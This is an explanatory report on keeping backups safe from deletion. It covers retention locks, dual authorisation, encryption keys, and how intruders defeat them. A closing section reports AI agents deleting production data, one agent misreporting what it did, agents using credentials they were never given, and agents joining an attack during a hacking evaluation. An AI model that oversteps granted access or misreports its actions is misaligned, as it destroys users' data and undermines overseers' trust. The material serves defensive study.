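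Dwell time starts when the intruder enters, while *N* starts at the deletion. If an intruder enters on 1 March, deletes the backups on 12 March and is discovered on 15 March, the dwell time is 14 days but *N* is three. Criminals who want a ransom also announce themselves, which tends to shorten *N*. The longer dwell times matter for damage that is harder to notice, such as backups that an intruder has been corrupting since the day of entry. If the intruder did the damage on the first day and nobody noticed it before noticing the intruder, a 14-day delay would be too short for about half of Mandiant's cases.

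An administrator may also be able to change the deletion delay. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* warns that someone with a backup administrator's credentials can shorten the soft-delete period in Azure unless the organisation has made soft delete "always-on". The graph of who can reach what therefore needs an arrow from the right to shorten the delay to "destroy backups".

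### Self-securing storage

In *Self-Securing Storage* (2000), Strunk, Goodson and colleagues proposed building the deletion delay into the storage device. They assumed that an intruder might control the operating system and hold an administrator's identity. Their device therefore keeps old versions of all data, whatever commands it receives from the computers that use it.

Whenever someone changes or deletes a file, the storage device moves the previous version into a "history pool" and keeps it there for a guaranteed period, called the detection window. Changing the window or erasing history requires separate access that an intruder who has taken over a server doesn't have, such as a physical switch on the device or a well-protected cryptographic key.

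The window of history that a pool can hold is roughly the pool's size divided by the amount of data written each day. Strunk and colleagues estimated it for a pool of 10 gigabytes, a fifth of a large disk at the time, using three earlier studies of how much data people write. The pool would hold 10 days of history at 1 gigabyte a day, over 70 days at 143 megabytes, and over 90 days at 110 megabytes. Compressing the data and storing only the differences between versions would extend the range to between 50 and 470 days. The basic overhead of the protection made their prototype less than 13 per cent slower than similar systems without it.

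An intruder can attack this design by filling the pool. At the full speed of the 100-megabit network in their tests, writing 10 gigabytes would take about 13 minutes. Strunk and colleagues considered three responses to a full pool and found a flaw in each:

- If the device discards the oldest versions, the intruder can push out the good data.
- If it stops keeping new versions, administrators can no longer trace what the intruder did.
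- If it refuses all further changes, nobody can work.

They chose to look for suspicious activity and slow down the machine responsible, so that a person could step in before the pool filled. They had not yet tested this in practice and wrote that experience would show how well it worked.

The same attack threatens current backup systems. *Hardening Enterprise Backups*, a guide from Continuity Software, which sells software for checking backup settings, warns that intruders can change enough data to make the next backups fill the storage. A system without a retention lock may then delete the existing backups to make room.

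### Retention locks

A retention lock is a storage rule that refuses to delete or overwrite a copy before a set date. Amazon's storage service S3 offers one called Object Lock, which AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes in detail. (AWS is Amazon Web Services.) It applies to individual versions of a file and works like this:

1. A backup job stores a copy, and S3 attaches a date before which nobody should delete it. The date comes from the job's request or from a default for the whole bucket.
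2. If an administrator asks to delete the file without naming a version, S3 reports success but only adds a marker that makes the file look deleted. The locked copy is still underneath.
3. If the administrator names the locked version, S3 checks the date and refuses.
4. After that date, an administrator with ordinary deletion rights can remove it.

Uploading a new file under the same name does not overwrite the old copy, because S3 stores the upload as a new version.

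The lock's mode determines whether a privileged user can override the refusal in step 3. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete the copy early by explicitly requesting to bypass the lock. In compliance mode, no user can delete the copy early or shorten the lock, not even the root user, which has the highest authority over the account.

Governance mode's requirement for an explicit bypass request adds little protection in the S3 web console, which includes the request by default. An administrator with the bypass permission can therefore delete a locked backup there. The requirement may still stop a script that omits the request.

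AWS Backup, a separate Amazon service, uses the same two names for locks on a whole vault (a collection of backups). Customers can remove even a compliance-mode vault lock during an initial "grace time". Azure similarly lets an organisation either leave a vault setting removable by a backup administrator or lock it.

| Service | Privileged users can lift it | Privileged users cannot lift it |
|---|---|---|
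| S3 Object Lock | Governance mode, with a special permission | Compliance mode |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock | Governance mode, with sufficient permissions | Compliance mode, after the grace time |
| Azure Backup | Immutability switched on but not locked | Immutability switched on and locked |

A lock that privileged users can lift protects backups from most staff and many faulty scripts, but not from an attacker who steals a credential that can lift it. The Storm-0501 attackers, for example, removed several locks before deleting a company's cloud backups.

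S3 also lets a customer delay the start of the retention period. With "variable retention", a copy stays locked while a setting called an event hold is on, and for a fixed period after someone releases the hold. With a 14-day period in compliance mode, nobody can erase the copy until 14 days after the release. Like soft delete, this gives the organisation time to notice a problem, but an administrator cannot shorten the delay once it has begun.

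### How retention locks fail

The simplest failure is a lock that nobody switched on. A bucket's default lock applies only to copies that arrive after it is set, so a company that sets it in June has to lock May's copies separately. An intruder can also remove a compliance-mode vault lock before its grace time ends.

A lock can also be too short. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and locks each one for seven days. An intruder who has been corrupting the database for two weeks can delete every copy older than a week, leaving seven locked copies that all contain the damage. This case is realistic, because Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days.

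In S3, a retention period in the upload request overrides the bucket's default, so a badly written backup job can lock a copy for only one day in a bucket whose default is 30. The owner can prevent this by setting a minimum and maximum period in the bucket's policy. Someone who can edit that policy could remove the limits, but this would not shorten compliance locks already in place.

An intruder can end a retention lock early by changing the backup server's clock. If a copy is locked until 31 October 2026 and the intruder moves the clock to 2030, the server treats the lock as expired. In its guide, Continuity Software calls this "time spoofing" and recommends a trusted time source, limits on repeated clock changes and two-person approval for changes to time settings. It names no victims. The risk is mainly to equipment that an organisation runs itself, because cloud storage customers presumably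 cannot change the provider's clock.

Closing the whole AWS account removes even the strictest lock, and AWS says this is the only way to delete a compliance-locked object early. Classmethod (2025), a Japanese cloud consultancy, quotes AWS documentation on what happens to backup vaults. AWS suspends the closed account for 90 days and keeps the backups intact. If the customer does not reopen the account in that time, AWS deletes the vault's contents, even if the vault is locked.

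Closing the account works like a soft delete with a 90-day delay. That is ample time to notice failed backup jobs, but the owner also has to regain control of the account, which an intruder may have taken over. The people and programs that can delete production should therefore not be able to close the backup account.

### What dual authorisation requires

Dual authorisation means that two separate parties must approve an operation before it runs. NIST's CP-9(7), an enhancement of its general backup control, requires this for deleting or destroying any backup information the organisation specifies, according to the online copy in myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*. SPARTA's *CP-9(7)*, a version for spacecraft operators, has the same wording.

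NIST's discussion, which is more specific than AC-5, calls for two qualified people who can judge whether the deletion follows the organisation's policies. It also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

Dual authorisation can satisfy Li and colleagues' rule even where one administrator runs both production and backups, because that administrator can delete production alone but needs a colleague to delete the backups. The organisation also has to restrict indirect ways of deleting backups, such as shortening the retention period or turning off soft delete.

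### Azure's Resource Guard

Azure puts the second permission in a separate object called Resource Guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* assigns the vault to a backup administrator and the guard to a security administrator. Once they have linked the two, a deletion works like this:

1. The backup administrator asks the security administrator for a role on the guard that allows protected operations.
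2. The security administrator grants the role for a limited time.
3. The backup administrator sends the deletion request.
4. Azure checks that the backup administrator has sufficient rights over both the vault and the guard. If either is missing, the request fails.
5. The security administrator withdraws the role, or it expires.

The security administrator sees whatever the organisation's request process shows. Microsoft suggests its own tool for granting temporary roles but allows other procedures, so the request might be a detailed form or just a phone call.

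The approval also lets the backup administrator carry out any operation that the guard protects until the role expires. Someone who asks for an hour to remove an old test copy could use it to delete every backup in the vault. The time limit should therefore be short, and the security administrator should check afterwards what the backup administrator did.

Turning off soft delete and removing the guard's protection always need the second permission, but organisations can exclude deleting backups, shortening retention and disabling immutability from the guard. If an organisation excludes deletion, one person can still delete the backups, subject to any soft-delete delay. The guard does not protect the production system, so one person with the right permissions can still delete the live machine.

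Microsoft lets customers put the guard in the vault's own subscription, in another subscription under the same directory, or under a separate directory. It says a separate directory gives the most isolation. The Storm-0501 attackers could presumably have taken over a guard under the directory they controlled and then approved their own request.

If the security administrator is unreachable, the deletion has to wait. This rarely does much harm, because old backups can usually stay another day. Microsoft's list of protected operations does not include restoring, so the company can still recover its data.

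### Amazon's multi-party approval

Amazon's approval system mainly controls who can access backups in an emergency. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) lists four protected backup operations: opening a path for restoring from a vault, revoking that path, attaching an approval team, and removing one. The list does not include deleting a backup, so customers who want to prevent deletions in AWS Backup have to rely on a vault lock.

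The approval team protects access to a "logically air-gapped vault", a backup vault with extra isolation. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* sets out the process:

1. Someone asks to open a restore path. AWS first checks that this person already has permission to make the request.
2. AWS puts the operation on hold and emails the approvers.
3. Each approver opens a web portal that shows who is asking, which operation they want, when and from which account they asked, and any comments they wrote.
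4. The approvers accept or reject the request.
5. As soon as enough of them accept, AWS carries out the operation with the requester's permissions, provided that the requester still has them.

AWS multi-party approval covers a single request, unlike the temporary role in Azure. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, approvers have 24 hours to respond. A missing response counts as a rejection, so the operation does not run if too few people answer. Changes to the team also need the team's approval, which stops an administrator from replacing the approvers with friends.

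The number of approvals is a compromise between availability and security. Suppose a team has five members, each with an 80 per cent chance of answering within a day and a 5 per cent chance of being under an intruder's control. This example uses invented figures and treats the members as independent.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that enough members answer | Chance that an intruder controls enough members |
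|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five members to approve would make the team very hard to subvert, but two out of three emergency requests would fail. Requiring three seems reasonable here. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running a test request every 90 days to find members who have stopped responding.

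The last column overstates the protection if all the approvers log in through one directory, because its administrator could reset their passwords and vote in their names. To prevent this, AWS began emailing each approver a six-digit code in February, which they must enter before their vote counts (AWS, 2026). This stops an administrator who controls only the logins, but one who also controls the company's email could presumably read the codes and cast all five approvers' votes.

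### Storage costs and privacy law

Nobody can free the space used by backups under a compliance lock. In *job retention forever in compliance vault lock*, a question on Amazon's support forum, a customer had mistakenly set a backup to be kept "forever" in a vault meant to hold backups for six days. Another user replied that nobody, not even Amazon, could remove the lock without closing the account, which would also delete all the other backups.

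If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping a 50-terabyte backup costs $1,000 for one month and $120,000 for ten years. An intruder can cause this expense deliberately, because in S3 anyone with permission to set a retention period can also extend it. Setting a maximum retention period in the bucket's policy limits the cost. AWS also suggests testing a retention period in governance mode before using compliance mode.

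Privacy law can require an organisation to erase data that it has locked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right in some circumstances to have their personal data erased without undue delay. Suppose a customer asks for this on 1 June and the company deletes her record from the live database that day. A backup made on 31 May with a 30-day lock will contain her record until 30 June. If the company restores that backup on 20 June, her record will reappear in the live database.

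The company can keep a short list of erased customers and delete their data again after every restore. It can also make locks last no longer than recovery requires, since a 30-day lock is easier to justify than a seven-year one. Strunk and colleagues faced a similar conflict, because users might not want anyone to see old drafts or embarrassing pictures. Their device let users hide old versions from everyone except the administrator, but it had no command for users to erase them, since an intruder could have used it too. Hiding old versions gives users some privacy but would not by itself satisfy a legal duty to erase. The company could also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be erased, which makes control of the keys more important.

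### Emergency accounts

A lock keeps the copies safe but does not guarantee that their owner can access them. An article on the AWS storage blog describes an intruder who takes over the backup account during a ransomware attack. The locked backups survive, but the company has to go through AWS support to get the account back.

AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends preparing a second AWS organisation, with its own logins, solely for recovery. When the approval team agrees, an account there receives a read-only restore path that mirrors the vault's contents. Amazon keeps every approval team in a single region, in Virginia, so an outage there could delay approval for a vault elsewhere.

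Many organisations instead keep an emergency account and store its credentials offline, in something like the battle box that Owens recommends. Some of the organisations he advised keep a laptop offline for use only in a disaster. Emergency or "break glass" credentials often bypass second factors and approvals because they have to work when normal logins fail.

An emergency account can let one person bypass the other safeguards. Suppose a company locks its backups in governance mode, requires two people to approve deletions, and keeps a login with full rights in a safe. Anyone who opens the safe can use that login to lift the locks and delete every backup without a second person's approval.

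An emergency account that can only read and restore avoids this problem. There is seldom an urgent reason to delete a backup, and if storage is full, the company can buy more. On some systems, the emergency login is the root login, which cannot be limited this way. A compliance-mode lock still prevents the root login from deleting the backups directly, but the company also has to guard against someone using that login to close the account that holds them.

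The company can also divide access to the account, for example by keeping the password in one safe and the second-factor device in another, with a different person holding the key to each. Recovery then depends on reaching both people, so each needs a deputy. Any use of the account should alert someone who cannot use it, and staff should change the password afterwards because whoever used it may have kept a copy.

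## Encryption keys as part of the recovery plane

Anyone who destroys the only key to an encrypted backup has in effect destroyed the backup. A retention lock does not prevent this, because it protects the stored copy, not the key. Suppose a company locks its backups until 30 November and an intruder destroys their only key on 8 October. The lock will still prevent anyone from deleting the copies, but nobody will be able to read them.

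Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes data whose encryption key has been destroyed as "crypto-shredded". It warns that destroying a key can also delete the resources that depend on it, and can breach a legal duty to keep the data.

### How one master key comes to protect everything

Cloud services normally use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the backup, and a master key, which stays inside the provider's key service, encrypts the data key. Engineers call this second step wrapping. A typical backup works like this:

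1. The backup program asks the key service for a new data key and receives it in two forms, plain and wrapped.
2. The program encrypts the backup with the plain data key and then erases that key from memory.
3. It stores the wrapped data key beside the backup.
4. To restore the backup, a program sends the wrapped data key to the key service. The service checks that the caller may use the master key, then unwraps the data key and returns it.

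The store holds the backup encrypted under a data key, along with that data key encrypted under a master key. Without the master key, nobody can recover the data key, so nobody can read the backup.

A company with 400 live disks and 1,000 backups might use a different data key for each. If one master key wraps all 1,400 data keys, destroying it makes every disk and backup unreadable, even if the backups are in another country under another administrator.

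A company can end up using the same master key for production data and its backups without choosing to. AWS lets customers encrypt backups of some kinds of data, such as S3 buckets, under a different key from the original, but backups of other kinds of data typically inherit the encryption settings of their source.

AWS lets customers keep the backup key for a logically air-gapped vault in a separate account, and recommends that this account belong to a different organisation. The customer must choose the key when creating the vault, because it cannot be changed later. By default, AWS encrypts these vaults with a key that it owns. The customer cannot delete this key, so an intruder who takes over the customer's account cannot delete it either, but the customer depends on AWS to look after it.

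### Rights over a key

An organisation can divide the rights over a backup key in much the same way as the rights over the backups:

| Right | What the holder can do | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | Make new backups | The nightly backup job |
| Decrypt | Read and restore backups | The restore account |
| Administer | Change who holds the other rights | A key administrator with no rights over production |
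| Schedule deletion | Make every backup under the key unreadable after a waiting period | No everyday account |
| Cancel deletion | Save the key during the waiting period | Several people, including someone who cannot schedule deletion |

When tracing what each identity can reach, the organisation should treat the right to administer the key as a path to deleting it.

The right to cancel a deletion is safe to give to several people, since it cannot destroy anything. AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* describes scheduling and cancelling as separate operations, so a customer can assign them to different people. Google's standard key administrator role includes both. If an intruder takes over the only account with that role, nobody else can cancel the deletion of a key.

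An administrator can also delete a key by mistake, thinking it is obsolete. AWS does not record how much data a key has encrypted, so the administrator has to work this out from past usage. Google Cloud suggests disabling the key first and watching the logs for failed attempts to use it. If a process runs quarterly, the key should stay disabled until that process has run. Google Cloud says that even these checks cannot guarantee that nobody needs the key. They are especially weak for old backups, since the key to last year's annual copy may go unused for months and still be essential.

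### Waiting periods and purge protection

The major cloud key services delay the destruction of keys, but they differ in who can shorten the delay.

| Service | Waiting period | Default | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | Whoever schedules the deletion chooses the period |
| Google Cloud | 1 to 120 days for most keys | 30 days | Nobody, once the key exists |
| Azure | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | Anyone with the right to purge, unless purge protection is on |

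An intruder who can schedule key deletions in AWS will presumably choose the shortest waiting period, which gives the owner seven days to notice and cancel. In Google's service, whoever creates a key sets its waiting period permanently, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, and an organisation can set a minimum period for all its new keys.

Azure requires two operations to destroy a key. Deleting the key hides it, and purging it, which requires a separate permission, erases it immediately. Microsoft recommends purge protection for encryption keys but leaves it off by default. When it is off, someone with both permissions can destroy a key before the waiting period ends. Microsoft says that nobody, including Microsoft, can override purge protection once it is on.

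In all three services, the key stops working as soon as someone schedules or requests its deletion, so nobody can use it to restore a backup until someone cancels the deletion. A live database may keep running for a while because it already has its plaintext data key in memory, but it fails when it next needs the master key, perhaps after a restart.

If a separate backup key is scheduled for deletion, the problem is less obvious because production carries on as normal. The first sign may be a failed nightly backup job. AWS suggests setting an alarm for any attempt to use a key during the waiting period before its deletion.

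Keeping a private copy of the key does not always make the data recoverable. AWS lets customers import key material they generated themselves, and if they delete only that material, they can import it again. But if they delete the AWS key that contained it, a new AWS key made from the same material cannot decrypt the old data, because AWS ties each encrypted item to details of the original key as well as to the material. This applies to symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt data and are the usual kind for stored data. Google, by contrast, lets customers restore a destroyed key by importing the original material again.

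### Re-encrypting data under a key the victim lacks

Criminals can also make data unreadable without touching its existing key. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes a group the company named Codefinger, which used stolen or publicly exposed AWS credentials to re-encrypt S3 data with its own keys. The group then demanded a ransom for those keys and set the files to be deleted within seven days.

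The group used an S3 option that lets a customer supply a key with each request. Amazon uses the key to encrypt or decrypt the file but does not keep it. Its logs record only a code computed from the key, which cannot be used to recover the key, so Amazon could not decrypt the files for their owners. The criminals used stolen credentials that already allowed them to read and write the data, and exploited no flaw in S3.

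Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, reported only two victims, neither of them its customers. It said there was no known way to recover the data without paying. However, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), a government advisory, owners could restore their files if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the old version of a file when someone writes a new one.

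Versioning would have helped only if the stolen credential could not delete the old versions. A backup in a separate account, with a credential that production did not hold, would have limited the loss to data written since the last backup, even without versioning on the live bucket. Separating the keys alone would not have been enough, because the criminals never needed the original key.

Halcyon advised customers to restrict who could encrypt data with customer-supplied keys. AWS announced on 6 April, in *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), that new buckets would no longer accept these keys by default. It also disabled the option on existing buckets in accounts that had never used it, but made no change to accounts that had data encrypted with such keys. This makes the attack harder, but an intruder who can overwrite files can still replace them with unreadable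 ones.

### Dividing a key among several people

If one person holds the only copy of a backup key, that person can read the backups, or make them unrecoverable by losing or destroying the key. Split knowledge gives each of two people a part of the key that is useless without the other. One way to do this is to generate a random string *R* as long as the key *K*, then give *R* to one person and *K* ⊕ *R* (the bitwise XOR of the two strings) to the other. XORing the two parts recovers *K*, but either part alone reveals nothing about it. This is better than cutting the key in half, which would reveal half of it to each person.

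In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible scheme, in which any *k* of *n* shares rebuild the key and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. For *k* = 2 it uses a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point does not. Here is a small example with remainders after division by 101:

1. The secret is 42. The owner picks a random slope, say 30, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 42 + 30*x*.
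2. The three shares are the values at 1, 2 and 3. These are 72, 102 and 132, which leave remainders of 72, 1 and 31.
3. The holders of the first two shares compare them. The slope is 1 − 72 = −71, which is the same as 30 when counting in remainders of 101.
4. They go back one step from the first share, 72 − 30, and recover 42.

Someone with only the first share knows that the line passes through 72 at *x* = 1. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 100, so they cannot rule out any of them. For a larger *k*, the scheme uses a curve determined by *k* points. Real systems use a prime much larger than 101.

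To compare designs, suppose for illustration that each share has a 0.05 chance of being stolen and a 0.05 chance of being lost, independently of the others.

| Design | Chance that a thief can rebuild the key | Chance that the owner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A single key | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Four full copies | 0.185 | 0.000006 |
| Two of two shares | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Three of three shares | 0.000125 | 0.143 |
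| Two of three shares | 0.00725 | 0.00725 |
| Three of five shares | 0.00116 | 0.00116 |

Suppose each share of a key has a 0.05 chance of being stolen and a 0.05 chance of being lost, independently of the other shares. If the key is split into two shares and both are needed, a thief must steal both, which has a chance of 0.05² = 0.0025. But the owner loses the key if either share is lost, and that chance is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, almost twice the risk with a single key. If the key is split into three shares and any two are enough, the thief's chance of stealing at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The owner has the same chance of being locked out, because that requires losing at least two shares.

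The threshold also determines how many people it takes to destroy the backups. It takes *k* people to read them and *n* − *k* + 1 to make them unreadable by erasing their shares. Under a two-of-two scheme, a production administrator who holds one share can delete production and then ruin every backup by erasing that share. A two-of-three scheme requires two people to read the backups or to make them unreadable, so it satisfies separation of duties as long as no one person can delete the backups or their keys some other way.

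In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) divided the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three parts to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part, which made it impossible to obtain the result, according to the association's notice, reposted in *When your security is too secure*. *WTF*, from heise online, observes that the association had considered collusion a greater risk than locking itself out. The IACR had to repeat the vote, with a two-of-three threshold, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

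The figures in the table assume that shares fail independently. If all three shares are in one password manager with a 0.01 chance of a break-in, that risk exceeds the 0.00725 for independent shares. The key is also whole on the computer that splits or rebuilds it, so staff should do this on an isolated machine.

### LastPass and the danger of reading

In 2022 an intruder stole backups from LastPass, which stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults. LastPass ran production in physical data centres and kept the backups at Amazon. This separation would have helped if the data centres had burned down, but it did not stop the intruder from reading the backups.

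ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, lists what anyone needed to download and decrypt them: an Amazon access key, the backup key, and another key to decrypt the backup key, which LastPass stored in encrypted form with its source code. The theft went as follows:

1. An intruder took over a developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code, including the encrypted backup key.
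2. On 12 August an intruder, perhaps the same one, broke into a senior engineer's home computer through a known flaw in its media software. A program recorded the engineer's master password.
3. LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. It believed that the backup key was still safe, because only four senior employees had the means to decrypt it in their work vaults.
4. The engineer was one of the four. The engineer's work vault held both the decryption key and an Amazon access key, and on 20 August the intruder exported its contents.
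5. By 22 September the intruder had copied the backups.

Opening LastPass's backups required three secrets, but two of them were in the same vault, so two break-ins were enough. Keeping the decryption key in four people's vaults guarded against losing it, but also gave an attacker four people to target. The engineer whose vault was breached had linked a personal account to the work account, so the same master password opened both. The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 for allowing senior staff to link accounts and open work vaults on personal devices.

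In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, LastPass reports that the intruder also stole a backup of a database used for second login factors, and that its "separately-stored" decryption key was among the stolen secrets (Toubba, 2023). Storing a key elsewhere protects the data only if a thief needs another break-in to reach the key.

The intruder obtained the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK. The passwords in customers' vaults had a further layer of encryption, under keys that depended on master passwords LastPass did not hold, but saved website addresses did not. The ICO found no evidence that the intruder had read the vault passwords. LastPass cannot take back the copied vaults, though, so a thief who keeps them can continue guessing weak master passwords.

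### Keeping keys apart and still restoring

LastPass had practical reasons to keep the decryption keys accessible. My TechDecisions reports that the keys were in a system that coordinated backups and in shared folders that engineers used for administration.

The nightly backup job does not need permission to read backups. With asymmetric encryption, production encrypts each copy with a public key, and only a private key kept elsewhere can decrypt it, so an intruder in production cannot read the old backups. However, the job will keep running if someone loses or deletes the private key. AWS warns that users can go on encrypting data this way without any error, although nobody will ever be able to decrypt it. A company could make backups for a year before discovering that none of them is readable.

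A restore test should start with fetching the key. If the key is split, enough holders to rebuild it must take part, to show that their shares still work. The key and the instructions for rebuilding it must also be stored outside the backup that the key opens, or the company faces the same circular dependency that Owens found in directories.

Two-of-three sharing suits a key that the company controls itself, such as one for an offline copy. For a master key that never leaves a cloud service, the company has to rely instead on divided rights and the waiting period, or keep a second backup under an unrelated key. If each of the two backups has its own single key, then with the same invented figures as before, the chance of losing both keys falls to 0.0025, but the chance that a thief gets at least one rises to 0.0975. A museum might accept the higher risk of theft for its public catalogue.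 A hospital could instead split the second key among three people, although restoring from that copy would take at least two of them.

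## How automated agents change the risk

A credential gives an agent and a person the same rights, but the agent may use them differently. It may find and use credentials that nobody gave it, and it may delete something to fix a fault. It can do great damage in seconds, and the threat of losing a job does not deter it. Much of the evidence for these differences comes from incident reports, often written by the person who lost the data.

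*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports and checked them against the most detailed accessible sources. It kept 199 cases in which an action the agent chose caused harm or served an attacker, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Wider use of agents and more press interest presumably explain some of that growth. In 72 of the cases, the harm happened outside tests and demonstrations. Only ten of those 72 involved an attacker, and the most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32.

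### Incidents since July 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted the production database of a customer called SaaStr. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent held production credentials, and reports blame the use of one database for both development and the live site. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put the loss at more than 1,200 records. The agent misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Wang and colleagues do not say what happened to the backups.

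In July 2026 a developer using Claude Opus 5 lost the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells the developer's own Reddit post for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The loss happened like this:

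1. The agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. The command uses a "shadow" database, a scratch area that Prisma empties before each use.
2. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow.
3. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files.

The reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared. The agent had not sent an explicit delete command, so a filter that looked for such commands could have missed the reset. Backups and other sources restored only part of the data. Antipov does not say where the developer kept the backups, so it is unclear whether the agent could have deleted them too. The agent told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. That was useful as an alert, but it is not evidence of why the agent chose that address.

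An agent can also make an unusable copy and then delete the original. One user reported that Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a person's files, had destroyed documents while reorganising them. iCloud had moved the contents to Apple's servers and left empty placeholders on the disk. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, leaving only empty files on the disk.

A widely reported case from October 2026 may not have involved an agent. The finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality show, disappeared from a server at the production company Mastiff. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an agent access to the server and that it deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, first denied that an agent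 had acted independently. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 later attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, after its investigation. Wang and colleagues list the story as one of two in their collection that conflict with their sources.

Nobody has published what rights the supposed agent held, but the accounts agree that Mastiff's backup failed and that the raw footage survived. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that editors now have to cut the season again and that TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. A working backup that the same login could not delete would have saved the edit, whether a person or an agent erased the original.

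### Using credentials that nobody handed over

At PocketOS, the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Wang and colleagues tested whether current models behave similarly. They rebuilt reported incidents offline with invented data. For nearly every incident, they also built a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. They ran five models on both versions, and a program checked the final state of the system for harm.

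One of these tests recreated an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, leading the Australian government to open an investigation in September 2026. In the test, a browser held a saved login to a restricted part of the portal. The agents used it to get in during 14 of 15 sessions, but they never entered the restricted part in the 30 control sessions.

Another test gave 70 agents a decryption task but withheld the keys from half of them. Each of these 35 received a note saying that its key had gone to a different agent by mistake. Their configuration also listed a message board that nobody had told them to use. Eleven of the 35 posted requests for their key there, the first 62 seconds into the run. None of the agents that held keys opened the board, so they shared no keys.

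The test copied the first step of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents in supposedly isolated environments shared a message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the attackers had reached internal datasets and service credentials. The incident happened during a hacking exercise, so it is weak evidence about an agent that someone has asked to fix a web page.

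People also use passwords they come across. But an employee may have access to a file containing an administrator's token for years and never open it, or may open it and know to leave the token alone. An agent may read the file while looking for the cause of an error and try the token straight away. An agent may therefore, in its first week, use a path from production to the backups that no employee has ever used.

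### Speed

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September 2026 a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, so the figures are weak evidence. If they are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second, and someone who stopped it after half a minute would still have lost about 14,000.

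An ordinary script can delete files as fast as an agent can, but someone usually writes it beforehand, and a colleague may read it or try it on test data. An agent can write and run a command within the same minute, so nobody has a chance to catch a mistake before the command runs. Safeguards that depend on a person watching and stepping in then come too late, although a deletion delay still helps.

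Asking a person to approve each command slows the agent down but does not ensure that the person reads the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

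### Deletion as a repair

Engineers often fix a broken test server by deleting it and building a new one, which is usually quicker than finding the fault. The same repair on a database that holds the only copy of some data destroys that data permanently. The agent at PocketOS tried this kind of repair on a production volume.

Press reports that Wang and colleagues cite blamed an outage at Amazon Web Services on a coding tool that chose to "delete and recreate the environment", but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, since a tool can only delete an environment if its permissions allow it. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident and ran it 30 times with one current model, the model never deleted the environment. They note that reports of such cases rarely include the conversation and tool outputs that led the agent to run the command, so anyone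 rebuilding an incident has to guess at them.

The catalogue lists an agent's attempt to recover from an error as the main cause in only two of its 199 cases, which suggests that this kind of repair is rare. This count is probably too low, because the catalogue gives each case only one cause and classes a deletion of the wrong database as "wrong target" even if the agent was trying to fix something. There were 25 "wrong target" cases.

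*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which measures how well agents operate a computer over long tasks, shows more directly how they respond to obstacles. In one task, an agent used up all the machine's storage and risked crashing it in order to continue. According to the paper's analysis, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to use aggressive or out-of-bounds methods when something blocked them.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. They wrote 544 scenarios covering eight kinds of work. Each offers six tools, three with ordinary rights and three with higher ones. Human reviewers discarded any scenario in which an ordinary tool could not do the job. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 models tested chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases.

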